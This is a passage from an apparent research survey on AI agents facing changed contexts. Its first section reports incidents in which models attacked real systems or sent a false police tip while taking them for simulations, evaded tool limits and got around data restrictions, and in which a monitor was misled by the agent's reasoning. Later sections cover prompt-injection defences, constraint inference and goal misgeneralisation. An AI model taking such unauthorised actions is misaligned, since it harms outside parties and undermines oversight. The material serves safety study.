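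### Noticing, concluding and acting

An agent that enters a new context has to notice a cue, draw the right conclusion from it and act on that conclusion. Anthropic's follow-up experiments suggest that each of these steps can fail separately.

Mythos 5 could recognise the cues. Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident separately to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described such results as real only about 1% of the time. For the internal research model, the figures were 66% for fresh copies and 31% while it was deliberately investigating the question. Asking a model about a transcript, as EvalDetectBench does, is closer to the test with fresh copies, so a high score on that benchmark is weak evidence that an agent will notice the same cues ten hours into a task.

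An agent can keep believing the wrong conclusion despite a great deal of evidence if one of the explanations it considers fits anything it could observe. Suppose an agent starts with the probabilities in the second column below. It then sees two independent signs, each of which always occurs on the real internet and in a perfect replica, but only 5% of the time in an ordinary simulation.

| Explanation | Before | After two signs |
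|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulation | 85% | 1% |
| Perfect replica | 10% | 66% |
| Real internet | 5% | 33% |

The signs practically rule out an ordinary simulation, but however many of them the agent sees, a perfect replica remains twice as likely as the real internet. If the agent had initially given a perfect replica a probability of 0.1%, with the rest going to an ordinary simulation, the probability of the real internet would have ended at 94%. A replica of the entire internet would be extremely hard to build, so 0.1% is a far more sensible starting figure. The internal research model reached the wrong conclusion in 75% of Anthropic's replays of its investigation, so the result was not a fluke.

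Commitment to a plan also seems to have affected whether the model thought its actions might affect real systems. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model about this. Soon after it decided to publish the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged the possibility. By action 250 of about 1,880, the share had dropped to about 15%, although the evidence that the systems were real kept growing. It later fell almost to zero, then jumped to about 40% after the agent's software condensed the record of the session for the second time. The model's estimate of its context therefore depended partly on its own earlier text.

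Training may have contributed. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suspects that this makes its models lean towards believing they are in one when they are unsure. Anthropic had also omitted from Mythos 5's training some early exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. In a later experiment, another model graded biased reasoning in simulated scenarios on a 10-point scale, where lower is better. The median score was 2 for a version with more of this training and 4 for the released model.

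Anthropic studied the last step, from conclusion to action, by editing the transcripts at critical points and letting the models continue. The right-hand column shows how often the models then took the next step outside the exercise or acted against the real target.

| Model | Edit | Share that went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs of a real system | about 45% |
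| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system is live on the public internet | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record that the company has existed for years | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the website that access is not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's message that prohibits access | 0% |

With stronger signs, the share of runs in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead as often as before. Only the plain statement stopped it, and even then it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22% of runs.

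Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real, so more evidence of this made no difference. It was wrong about what it was allowed to do. When Anthropic asked it to divide its confidence among three explanations, it gave an average of 25% to the possibility that it was attacking a real company with no connection to the exercise. Yet it questioned its permission in only 1.5% of the replays. When Anthropic asked who had authorised the attack and whether that authorisation covered a real company's system, it always conceded that it had no permission.

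SayDo shows a similar gap in a different setting. In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the model flagged the hazard before it acted. The share was 90% for single answers and 55% for step-by-step control. The second figure is lower partly because Alt counted only what the model had written before the unsafe step. So in most of the single-answer failures, the model identified the hazard but did not act on that conclusion. In step-by-step control, the model never mentioned the hazard in 32% of unsafe episodes, and it may have failed to notice some of those hazards.

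Two changes to the instructions made the models more likely to stop. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder that only the named systems were in scope came immediately before the decision, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. Anthropic also gave the internal research model a command for quitting without penalty if its environment had failed. The model then gave up within four steps in every replay from the point where its target had shut down. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to quit, but its command did not work.

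The one model that stopped by itself was probably lucky. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the internal research model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If each further stretch of ten actions gave it the same independent chance, it would take about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping:

1 − 0.945¹² ≈ 0.49

If its decisions were not independent, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic says it does not know which possibility is closer to the truth. When newer models continued from the same point, Claude Mythos 5.1 stopped in about 14% of replays and Claude Opus 5 in none. Both did better than Mythos 5 at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, so progress is hard to summarise in one number.

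An agent's wrong conclusion about its context can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested a language-model monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when it could not read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. For an independent check on an agent's context, operators should give the monitor the tool results without the agent's interpretation.

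### Cases without a hidden connection

A false statement about internet access can't explain every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on August 4. During a cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it access, so the failure did not depend on a connection that nobody knew about. In September, Anthropic had not yet assessed whether the model still took its surroundings for a simulation.

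Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, covers milder cases from tests and from work inside the company. Models ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data, and evaded limits on their own tool for reading web pages. Anthropic considers these cases significantly less severe than the earlier incidents and says they had minimal real-world impact.

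Much can depend on a constraint that nobody wrote down. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide on July 18. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms. A made-up tip does no harm on a mock website, but on the real one it could waste detectives' time or point them towards an innocent person. The submission alone does not show whether the model mistook the site for a mock-up or had not considered who would read the tip.

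### What developers' incident reports can show

The four cases show that capable models can spend hours acting on real systems while describing those systems as part of an exercise. The edited replays add some evidence about causes, because they change one part of the situation and keep the rest the same.

The reports contain much less information about how often such failures happen. In July, Anthropic counted six harmful runs among 141,006 in which a model could have obtained internet access, or about 1 in 23,500. Many of those runs may never have connected, so the rate among runs that reached the internet could be higher. The figure is also accurate only if the July search found every case, and it missed one. The Philadelphia police heard about the false tip only in October and called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

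The reports also can't establish what a model believed. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to one question, but in 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note. Anthropic's tools for reading a model's internal activity suggested hidden doubts in some places, but these tools can produce false explanations, and the company treats their results as weak evidence. "The model concluded that it was in a simulation" is therefore best read as a description of what the model wrote.

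Replays also have weaknesses. They begin partway through a transcript that already contains questionable actions, which may encourage more of them, and another model often has to imitate the outside world's responses. Anthropic also built complete simulations of a similar exercise and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. But whenever the models caused severe harm, they had described at least part of the situation as fake, and this time they were right. It is hard to test safely whether a model recognises a real situation, because a safe test can't put the model in one.

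Anthropic also chose what to investigate and publish, and it relied heavily on its own models to classify the results. Outsiders can check some of this, because the company has released the Mythos 5 transcript and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate all four incidents. The agreement gives METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

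## Representing the constraints that apply

An agent that has recognised its context still needs to know what it must not do there. Developers can write a constraint in several forms, and the form determines how much of their work still applies when the context changes. The hospital's rule that a corridor must be kept clear for stretchers during a major incident can illustrate each form.

### Four forms of constraint

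In a constrained Markov decision process, a constraint is a cost with a limit. The agent looks for the policy that will

maximise E[Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ dᵢ for every i

Here r is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, cᵢ is the cost for one kind of harm, dᵢ is the limit on the total of that cost, and E is the average over everything that might happen. For the stretcher corridor, the cost could be 1 per entry and the limit 0. The same cost and limit apply when the floor is wet, but the trained policy may exceed the limit because the same actions now take the robot to different places. Developers therefore have to test the policy again and perhaps retrain it.

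An average can also hide violations in a rare context. Say that the limit is 0.01 collisions per journey. The robot makes 99% of its journeys on the wards, with 0.005 collisions each, and 1% in the emergency department, with 0.4 each. Its overall average is

0.99 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.4 ≈ 0.009

which is within the limit, although the emergency department gets 40 times the permitted rate. A separate limit for each context prevents this, but only in contexts that the developers have listed.

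A logical rule, such as "never come within half a metre of a person", is stricter. A program called a shield can enforce it by checking each action before the agent carries it out and blocking any that might break the rule. On a dry floor the robot needs half a metre to stop, so the shield makes it brake when a person is 1 metre ahead. On a wet floor it needs a whole metre, so the same shield brakes too late and the robot slides until it touches the person. The rule still applies on the wet floor, but the shield's prediction of what braking does has to be learned again. *ILCL* (2025) similarly learns logical rules from demonstrations, transfers them to new, randomly generated environments, and trains a new policy in each one.

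A norm can also state when it applies. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, write norms as

P(X) → φ(X)

which means that if the fact P is true of X, the agent has a reason to act in the way φ describes. "If a major incident is in force, keep the stretcher corridor clear" has this form, and it stops applying when the incident ends. The norm carries over to any hospital that has such a corridor. The robot may still have to learn how that hospital announces an incident, and somebody has to rank the norm against others it has never clashed with before.

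The constraints on a language-model agent usually take the form of a permission policy over tool calls. A tool call is a structured request to another program, such as an order that names a supplier, an item and a quantity. A checker compares each call with a list of rules and allows or blocks it. The checker works the same way in every context, but a list written for one task may be useless for the next. The rules also refer to tool names and arguments rather than consequences, so an order sent to a test copy of the ordering system can pass the same check as a real one.

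| Form | The stretcher corridor | What carries over | What needs new data or a new decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost with a limit | Each entry costs 1, and the limit is 0 | The cost and the limit | The policy that stays within the limit |
| Rule with a shield | Never enter the corridor | The rule | The prediction of where each action leads |
| Norm with a condition | Keep the corridor clear during an incident | The norm and its condition | How to recognise the condition, and the ranking against other norms |
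| Permission policy | Block any route request that includes the corridor | The checker and any permanent bans | The permissions for each task |

None of the four tells the agent that the hospital has reserved the corridor. Either somebody supplies that fact or the agent infers it.

### Inferring a constraint from behaviour

People who know the rules reveal some of them by where they do not go. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a calculation. They assume that people mostly choose good paths but sometimes choose worse ones, so that the probability of a path depends on its reward R:

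P(path) = e^R(path) / Z

Dividing by Z, the sum of e^R over all possible paths, makes the probabilities add up to 1. A constraint rules out some paths, so Z shrinks and each remaining path becomes more likely. If the excluded paths had total probability p, N observed paths that all avoid them become (1/(1 − p))ᴺ times as likely.

Suppose that, without any constraint, a walker would use a certain corridor 20% of the time. The robot watches 30 people and none of them uses it. If the corridor is open, the probability of this is

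0.8³⁰ ≈ 0.001

If the corridor is closed to everyone, the observation has probability 1, which is about 800 times its probability if the corridor is open. Scobee and Sastry treat all constraints as equally likely beforehand. If the robot instead starts with a 1% probability that the corridor is closed, the observation raises that to about 89%.

The calculation treats the 30 people as independent. If they walked in six groups of five and each group followed its leader, they made only six independent choices. The probability of six avoidances is 0.8⁶, or 26%, so the robot should end with a probability of about 4%.

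To find several constraints, the algorithm starts with none. Among the places, actions and features that no demonstrator used, it forbids the one with the highest predicted use. It then recalculates the predictions and repeats until another constraint would hardly improve the fit. Developers need a limit like this because forbidding everything that nobody demonstrated would fit best. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes penalizing the size of the constraint set as another way to limit it.

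Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a simulated grid of 81 squares with 100 demonstrations. It found forbidden squares, a forbidden action and a forbidden feature, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so the demonstrations would rarely have included that move even if it were allowed. The delivery robot would have the same problem. If people would use a corridor only 0.1% of the time when it was allowed, the robot would have to watch about 6,900 people avoid it before the probability of that happening by chance fell to 0.001. The corridor could still be on the robot's shortest route, because the robot has different errands.

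They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. They first learned the reward from people who crossed the same floor without the obstacle, so the inferred constraints represented what had changed since. The algorithm found the obstacle but missed part of it, and it wrongly marked three free squares as forbidden. Using an earlier baseline in this way suits an agent that meets new contexts, but it works only if the walkers' goals have stayed the same. During a major incident, staff may have no errands at the far end of the corridor. If they would now use it only 2% of the time even without a rule, there is a 55% chance that they would avoid it 30 times in a row, so 30 avoidances are little evidence of a rule.

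Methods in this field generally have the weakness that they need to know the reward. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour. For example, people may avoid a corridor because it is forbidden or because it is cold. A robot carrying urgent blood should respect a ban but can ignore the cold, and it cannot tell from people's paths alone which reason applies. The methods therefore usually assume that the reward is known and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also starts from Scobee and Sastry's formulation.

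An inferred constraint may also fit only the system that the agent observed. Careful drivers avoid collisions and every state from which they could no longer prevent one. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) finds that these methods approximately learn this larger set, whose size depends on the system's dynamics. For example, a robot that watches other robots on dry floors may learn to stay half a metre from walls at full speed. That is too close on a wet floor, although the rule against hitting walls still applies there.

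### When the reason has lapsed

Suppose the 30 people avoided the corridor during a major incident, which has since ended. The robot returns 12 hours after its last observation. The formula contains no times, so it still gives a probability of 89% that the corridor is closed. If such closures last three hours on average and can end at any moment, the probability that this one is still in force is

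0.89 × e^(−12/3) ≈ 0.016

or less than 2%. The original inference was sound, but the robot has applied it to a different context.

A few new observations may not correct the mistake. Suppose five people pass in the night and none of them uses the corridor. This happens 33% of the time even when the corridor is open, so it is weak evidence. A robot that adds these people to the earlier 30 calculates 0.8³⁵, or about 0.0004, and becomes more confident in a rule that no longer exists. Staff may also keep avoiding the corridor out of habit. If a second robot then learns from the first, it counts the first robot's avoidance as further evidence for the rule.

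The method can also drop a valid rule too easily. Scobee and Sastry require that no demonstration violates a constraint, so a single visitor who walks through the corridor by mistake rules it out. A more tolerant model could assume that 2% of people break the rule. Thirty avoidances followed by one violation would then still be about 44 times as likely with the rule as without it:

(0.98³⁰ × 0.02) / (0.8³⁰ × 0.2) ≈ 44

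Scobee and Sastry mention a relaxation of this kind as future work.

The robot can infer from people's paths where they do not go, but not why. If it stores only "corridor closed", its record doesn't include when the constraint stops applying. If it stores "closed while the major incident lasts", it can drop the constraint when the incident ends. The robot will usually have to get that condition from a sign, a message or a written procedure. Until it does, it can store the time of the last observation with each inferred constraint and lower its confidence as the observation ages.

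### Permissions written for the task at hand

An agent that can do many kinds of work needs a different permission policy for each request. For example, sending an email is expected if the user asked for a reply, but suspicious if the user asked for a summary. People cannot write a policy for every request in advance, so several systems have a language model write one when the request arrives.

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, call their version Conseca. The model that writes the policy receives the request, the tool manuals and some context that the developers trust, such as email addresses and file names. It does not receive the contents of emails, where an attacker could hide instructions for the agent (prompt injection). An ordinary program then enforces the policy, so hidden instructions cannot create an exception. If a user asks for replies to urgent work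 emails, the policy lets the agent send messages with "urgent" in the subject line from the user's account to work addresses, and it blocks deletion.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tried 20 tasks with files and emails, five times each.

| Policy | Tasks completed out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate actions? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed: no changes to anything | 0.0 | Yes |
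| Written for the task | 12.0 | Yes |

The generated policies thus allowed about as much work as the permissive fixed policy and still blocked the inappropriate actions. The evidence for the last column is limited because it comes mainly from one planted email, which asked the agent to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one where the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

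That exception leads to the main limitation. If the user writes "do what my manager's email asks", the policy writer cannot know which actions to permit, because it may not read the email. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, deal with this by letting the policy change during the task. A language model proposes a new policy when the agent learns something. A solver, which is a program that checks logical formulas, then compares the set A(P′) of calls that the new policy permits with the set A(P) that the old one permits. If

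A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

the change only narrows the permissions, and it takes effect automatically. Otherwise it adds permissions and needs approval.

In their example, the agent opens an email with a to-do list that includes posting a summary on Slack, a messaging service. The new permission to post is an expansion. The agent then looks up the user's Slack name, and the policy narrows to messages to that name. Later the agent reads an email with a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if the model that writes the policy adds a permission to do this, the solver classifies it as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

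On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday office tasks with planted attacks, the results were

| Set-up | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved | 1.0% |
| Updates, with a person reviewing the first policy and each expansion | 0% |

On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both benchmarks, the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Most of the improvement on AgentDojo came from the first policy, which the model writes before reading anything untrusted. The guarantee that permissions never grow without approval did not contribute to the 1.0% result, because Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user who approves everything. A careful reviewer would have few updates to check, since only 6% of them expanded permissions.

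The check limits how many calls the policy permits but cannot determine whether they are the right ones. If an attacker controls the Slack look-up and it returns the attacker's name, the updated policy permits messages only to the attacker. The solver accepts this change without approval because the earlier policy permitted messages to anyone. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs, such as tricking an agent into choosing one valid product over another.

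Newer systems try to tighten the policies. Conseca checks each action separately, so if it allows one email, it would allow a thousand. *Sapien* (2026) generates policies that take earlier actions into account. For the hospital's ordering agent, such a policy could permit one order per item per day. *AgentCap* (2026) uses a fixed policy that ties each tool to certain kinds of task and prevents an agent from holding dangerous combinations of permissions at once. Such a rule could keep the ordering agent from spending money while reading emails from outsiders.

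Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, built a test in which every violation uses a permitted tool, so checking tool names against a list would catch none of them. They found that putting the policy in the agent's instructions did not reliably prevent violations. Compared with that approach, a separate guard model they trained reduced successful attacks by 40–44% and rejected fewer legitimate calls. The reduction is relative, so if half of the attacks had succeeded before, 28–30% would still succeed.

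Language models may also give themselves more privilege than a task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tests for this by giving eleven models tasks with six tools each. Any one of the tools is enough for the task, but three have more power than it needs. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes an evaluation that found substantial over-privilege in ten frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models made more errors when the request was incomplete or the task was loosely defined, which is common in unfamiliar situations.

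Writing a policy for each task allows for new tasks without retraining, but the policy will fit a new context only if the model that writes it is given information about that context. If the hospital has declared a major incident and nobody has added this to the trusted information, the model will write a policy for an ordinary evening.

### Whether silence means yes or no

Every policy leaves some actions out, so it needs a default for them. Conseca and Progent block unmentioned actions, while Scobee and Sastry's algorithm allows any action it has found no reason to forbid. Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip to the Philadelphia police involved such a gap, because its instructions did not mention forms.

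The better default depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that an unmentioned action is unacceptable, h the harm from wrongly allowing it, and b the loss from wrongly blocking it. Blocking is better on average if

p · h > (1 − p) · b, or p > b / (b + h)

If wrongly blocking an order wastes 5 minutes of a pharmacist's time and wrongly placing one wastes 500, the agent should block unmentioned orders when p is above 1%. If an unnecessary look at the stock levels wastes only 1 minute, the agent should block looking only when p is above 83%. This supports a mixed default, in which the agent may read harmless information freely but needs explicit permission to change anything. Shi and colleagues used a mixed default on AgentDojo, allowing non-sensitive, read-only tools in every task.

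Blocking by default also causes failures. In Tsai and Bagdasarian's tests, policies rejected harmless steps that were not strictly necessary, such as creating an empty summary file before writing to it. Their simple agent could not find another way. Developers can instead put the default into the agent's instructions. One wording in *OverAct* (2026) limits the agent to actions that the user explicitly requested, and another tells it to ask one question if the request is ambiguous. Such an instruction leaves the agent room for judgement, but the agent might not follow it.

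No default action helps if doing nothing also violates a constraint. For example, if a robot carrying blood for a casualty stops outside the stretcher corridor, it follows the rule to keep the corridor clear but fails to deliver the blood as required.

### When the agent cannot obey every constraint

Jones, Wray and Laird (2026), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, examine what an agent needs to know when no available action satisfies all of its constraints and nobody foresaw the conflict. They outline a process with five steps:

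1. Recognise that the conflict is new, before acting on the existing policy.
2. Determine what type of conflict it is.
3. Look for further information that might bear on it.
4. Propose several courses of action, evaluate them and choose one.
5. Carry it out and check whether the conflict has gone away.

The type matters because it determines which remedies can work. The table below gives their types with examples from the hospital.

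| Type | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infeasibility | Two rules contradict each other | One rule requires the east lift for blood, and another bans robots from it |
| Incommensurability | The rules protect values without a common measure | Privacy against speed |
| Resource contention | Two duties need the same time or space | Two wards need blood at once, and there is one robot |
| Causal preclusion | Obeying one rule makes another impossible to obey | Opening a fire door saves time but locks the pharmacy |
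| Epistemic uncertainty | The agent lacks information | The robot does not know whether the corridor is reserved |
| Probabilistic uncertainty | Outcomes are random | The lift sometimes stalls, so no route is sure to be on time |

Developers can often find contradictions between rules by comparing them before release. Jones and colleagues focus on conflicts that arise from the situation, because nobody can list every situation in advance. They illustrate these conflicts with two sets of simulations of an autonomous naval ship.

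In the first, the ship has urgent orders to return to port. When it is 20 nautical miles away, it discovers that a sailor fell overboard 5 to 15 miles back. It has fuel to go back about 10 miles, so it can reach the sailor in about half the cases. Jones and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated cases with policies that gave different weights to the rescue and the return and kept different fuel reserves. Some settings gave a reasonable balance on average, but in some runs the ship turned away from a sailor it had already spotted. A policy of heading for port when fuel ran low, unless a rescue had begun, performed almost as well and never turned away from a sailor it had spotted.

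The duty to rescue thus becomes stronger once the ship has detected the sailor. A conditional norm can express this directly, but a cost with a limit can do so only if the state records whether the ship has detected the sailor. A designer who did not foresee the case could easily leave that out.

In the second set, pirates attack four merchant ships at once, and the naval ship can protect only one. All four cases fall under the same duty, so a ranking of duties does not help. Jones and colleagues compared three strategies over 1,000 runs: help the closest ship, help the one with the highest ransom, or help the one with the greatest expected saving. With invented numbers for three ships, the choice could look like this:

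| Ship | Ransom | Chance of arriving in time | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest | 10 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Middle | 60 | 0.6 | 36 |
| Farthest | 100 | 0.2 | 20 |

The three strategies choose the closest, the farthest and the middle ship respectively. In the simulations, the strategy based on expected savings avoided the most ransom, as expected, because success was measured by ransom avoided and the strategy used good estimates of it. A different strategy could have done best if the measure had counted injured crew members.

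In a variation, command reports in a memo that merchant ships of all sizes are now getting water cannons to defend themselves. If the naval ship ignores the memo, it wastes effort on ships that could have protected themselves. But before using the memo, it has to judge whether the source is trustworthy, since the same claim in a random social media post should carry less weight. In another case, which Jones and colleagues describe without reporting simulation results, the ship has to choose between responding to a pirate attack and responding to an unidentified object adrift. It sends a drone to mark the object with a beacon and deals with the pirates first, which removes the conflict without ranking the duties.

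Jones and colleagues collected no human judgements, so their claims about what people would expect are their own assessment. For the sailor, they cite research on the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to do more for a particular person than for an unknown one. That research describes how people behave, but people may disagree about whether a ship should behave the same way. The simulations show that additional knowledge can change the decision. Jones and colleagues did not test an agent that carries out all five steps, and they assumed the first step, recognising that the conflict is new.

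If every available action breaks a rule, a shield that only blocks rule-breaking actions leaves the agent with no permitted action. Jones and colleagues note that one existing safety layer, designed to prevent collisions, does not rank the available actions when a violation is unavoidable.

### Separating norms from goals

In GRACE, the design by Jahn and colleagues, a separate Moral Module works out which types of action are permissible, using a ranked set of conditional norms. A Decision-Making Module, which contains the original agent, chooses the most useful action of those types. A Guard then checks the chosen action and can block it. In some applications the Guard amounts to a shield whose rules come from the Moral Module. People can inspect and change the norms without retraining the agent, which helps when a new context brings new rules.

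In one example, an AI therapist has norms to protect private data and to follow the patient's wishes, with the patient's wishes ranked higher. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is private, so the system protects it and does nothing. A Moral Advisor, which could be a person or a committee, tells the system that it should have reported the risk and explains why. The Moral Module then adds a norm to report foreseeable harm and ranks it above privacy. When the system next decides to report a risk, the Guard checks that the system is about to call an emergency number.

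The new norm covers later patients but comes too late for the first. A designer can avoid some of these failures by adding norms before release. The rest will show up only when a case arises that the system's norms do not cover.

A problem also arises when the patient repeats the message and adds a request not to intervene. The norm to report harm now conflicts with the norm to follow the patient's wishes, and nobody has ranked them. GRACE treats following either norm as permissible and leaves the choice to the Decision-Making Module. That module can estimate how serious the risk is, but its purpose is to pursue the agent's goal. Norms and goals are therefore no longer separate in the kind of new conflict that Jones and colleagues study, unless the designers add a rule for such cases, for example to ask a person.

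If the ranking of norms is explicit, a program can detect before the agent acts that two norms apply, require incompatible actions and have no ranking between them. This would give the agent a sign of a new context that does not depend on unusual sensor readings, provided the agent has recognised the facts that make both norms apply. GRACE has not yet been tested on this. Jahn and colleagues report two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, and plan to measure reliability and the loss of performance once they have built the full system.

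## Representing the objective when the context changes

An agent can obey every constraint and still pursue the wrong objective. Suppose that in every test of the delivery robot, a nurse was waiting at the nurses' station to take the medicines. The robot may have learned to bring medicines to a nurse or to drive to the station, and the tests can't show which. If the nurses have left to treat casualties, a robot that learned only to drive to the station will still steer skilfully around every trolley, but it will stop at the station even though no nurse is there.

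### A capable agent with the wrong goal

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new context but uses them for a goal that its developers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this from goal misspecification, in which somebody states a goal that only approximates what they want. In its example of misspecification, AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them, but not more accurate.

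In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin, so the stated reward is correct. They trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end, and then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

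The 100,000 training levels were varied, but the coin was always at the end of the level. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin much more reliably. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues placed coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the agent then handled coins placed anywhere in a level. In a maze game, though, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent kept heading for the usual corner until the reward could appear across quite a large region.

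It can be hard to tell which wrong goal an agent has learned. The CoinRun agent could have been moving right or looking for the wall at the end. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent passed through it and kept going in all 114 cases. But its critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, assigned the highest value to the position just before the wall. Developers who looked only at the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

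An agent may do badly in a new context because it pursues the wrong goal or because it lacks the skill. Langosco and colleagues separated these two failures by calculating whether a path looks more like the pursuit of some goal or the output of a fixed rule. On a small grid, they calculated a probability of more than 99.9% that a path straight to the wrong square was goal-directed, compared with about 7% for an agent that had memorised one route and otherwise wandered. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

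*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) instead represents the policy as a decision tree that people can read. In its example, the goal and a patch of lava stayed in the same places throughout training, and the tree showed before any further test that the agent had not learned the general goal. The agent then got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. By Langosco and colleagues' definition, getting stuck is closer to a lack of skill than to goal misgeneralisation, but the tree still gave a useful warning.

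More training of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an intended goal and an unintended goal that have the same best policies in every training situation. In some other situation, every policy that is best for the unintended goal does very badly on the intended one. The paper proves that training can then produce a capable agent that misgeneralises. The proof assumes that training may return any capable agent that does best in the training situations, so it doesn't show how likely this failure is.

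### Which goal an agent learns

When several goals fit an agent's training, developers would like to predict which one it will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it mostly followed colour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that their agents relied more on shape, so developers can't safely assume that a new agent will favour either colour or shape.

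Brown and Young trained 298 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, some with one goal and others with two goals in succession. They then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects. The agents trained without distracting objects never had to choose between objects during training, yet one score per object was enough to predict their more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs held back for checking.

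The agents also kept some of their first goal after training on the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model that gives each feature of an object a value. Training raises the values of the current goal's features until those values add up to a target. The table shows a simplified version in which the target is 4 and all features are equally easy to learn.

| | Black | Red | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
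| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on a black diamond | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| After further training on a red diamond | 2 | 1 | 3 |

When the second stage begins, "diamond" already supplies 2 of the 4 points, so "red" gains only 1, and nothing lowers the value of "black". If the agent now has to choose between a black ring and a red one, it picks the black one with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(2 − 1)) ≈ 73%

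although its latest training rewarded red. An agent's behaviour in a new context can therefore depend on a stage of training that its developers regard as superseded.

The full model predicted the agents' choices better than a version that considered only the last stage. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so order probably matters less than in this example. All the results come from one type of network in one maze game, with a single training run for each sequence of goals. It is not yet known whether the model works for language models, which go through more stages of training.

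### Training on situations that separate the goals

If a few informative levels can correct an agent's goal, developers could look for such levels deliberately. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study a training method that searches for them. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the substitute goal perfectly in it but do badly on the true goal.

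Ordinary training maximises average reward, so it can overlook rare levels. Suppose a delivery to a nurse earns 1, and the nurse is away from the station in 1% of simulated journeys. A robot that always drives to the station averages 0.99, so developers who stop training at 0.98 will accept it. During an incident in which the nurse is away for 90% of journeys, the same robot averages 0.10. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general result for rewards between 0 and 1. If training stops within ε of the best average, an agent with the wrong goal can pass whenever the levels that distinguish that goal from the right one make up at most ε of the total.

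Their alternative uses regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible result in a level θ:

G(π, θ) = max_π′ V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

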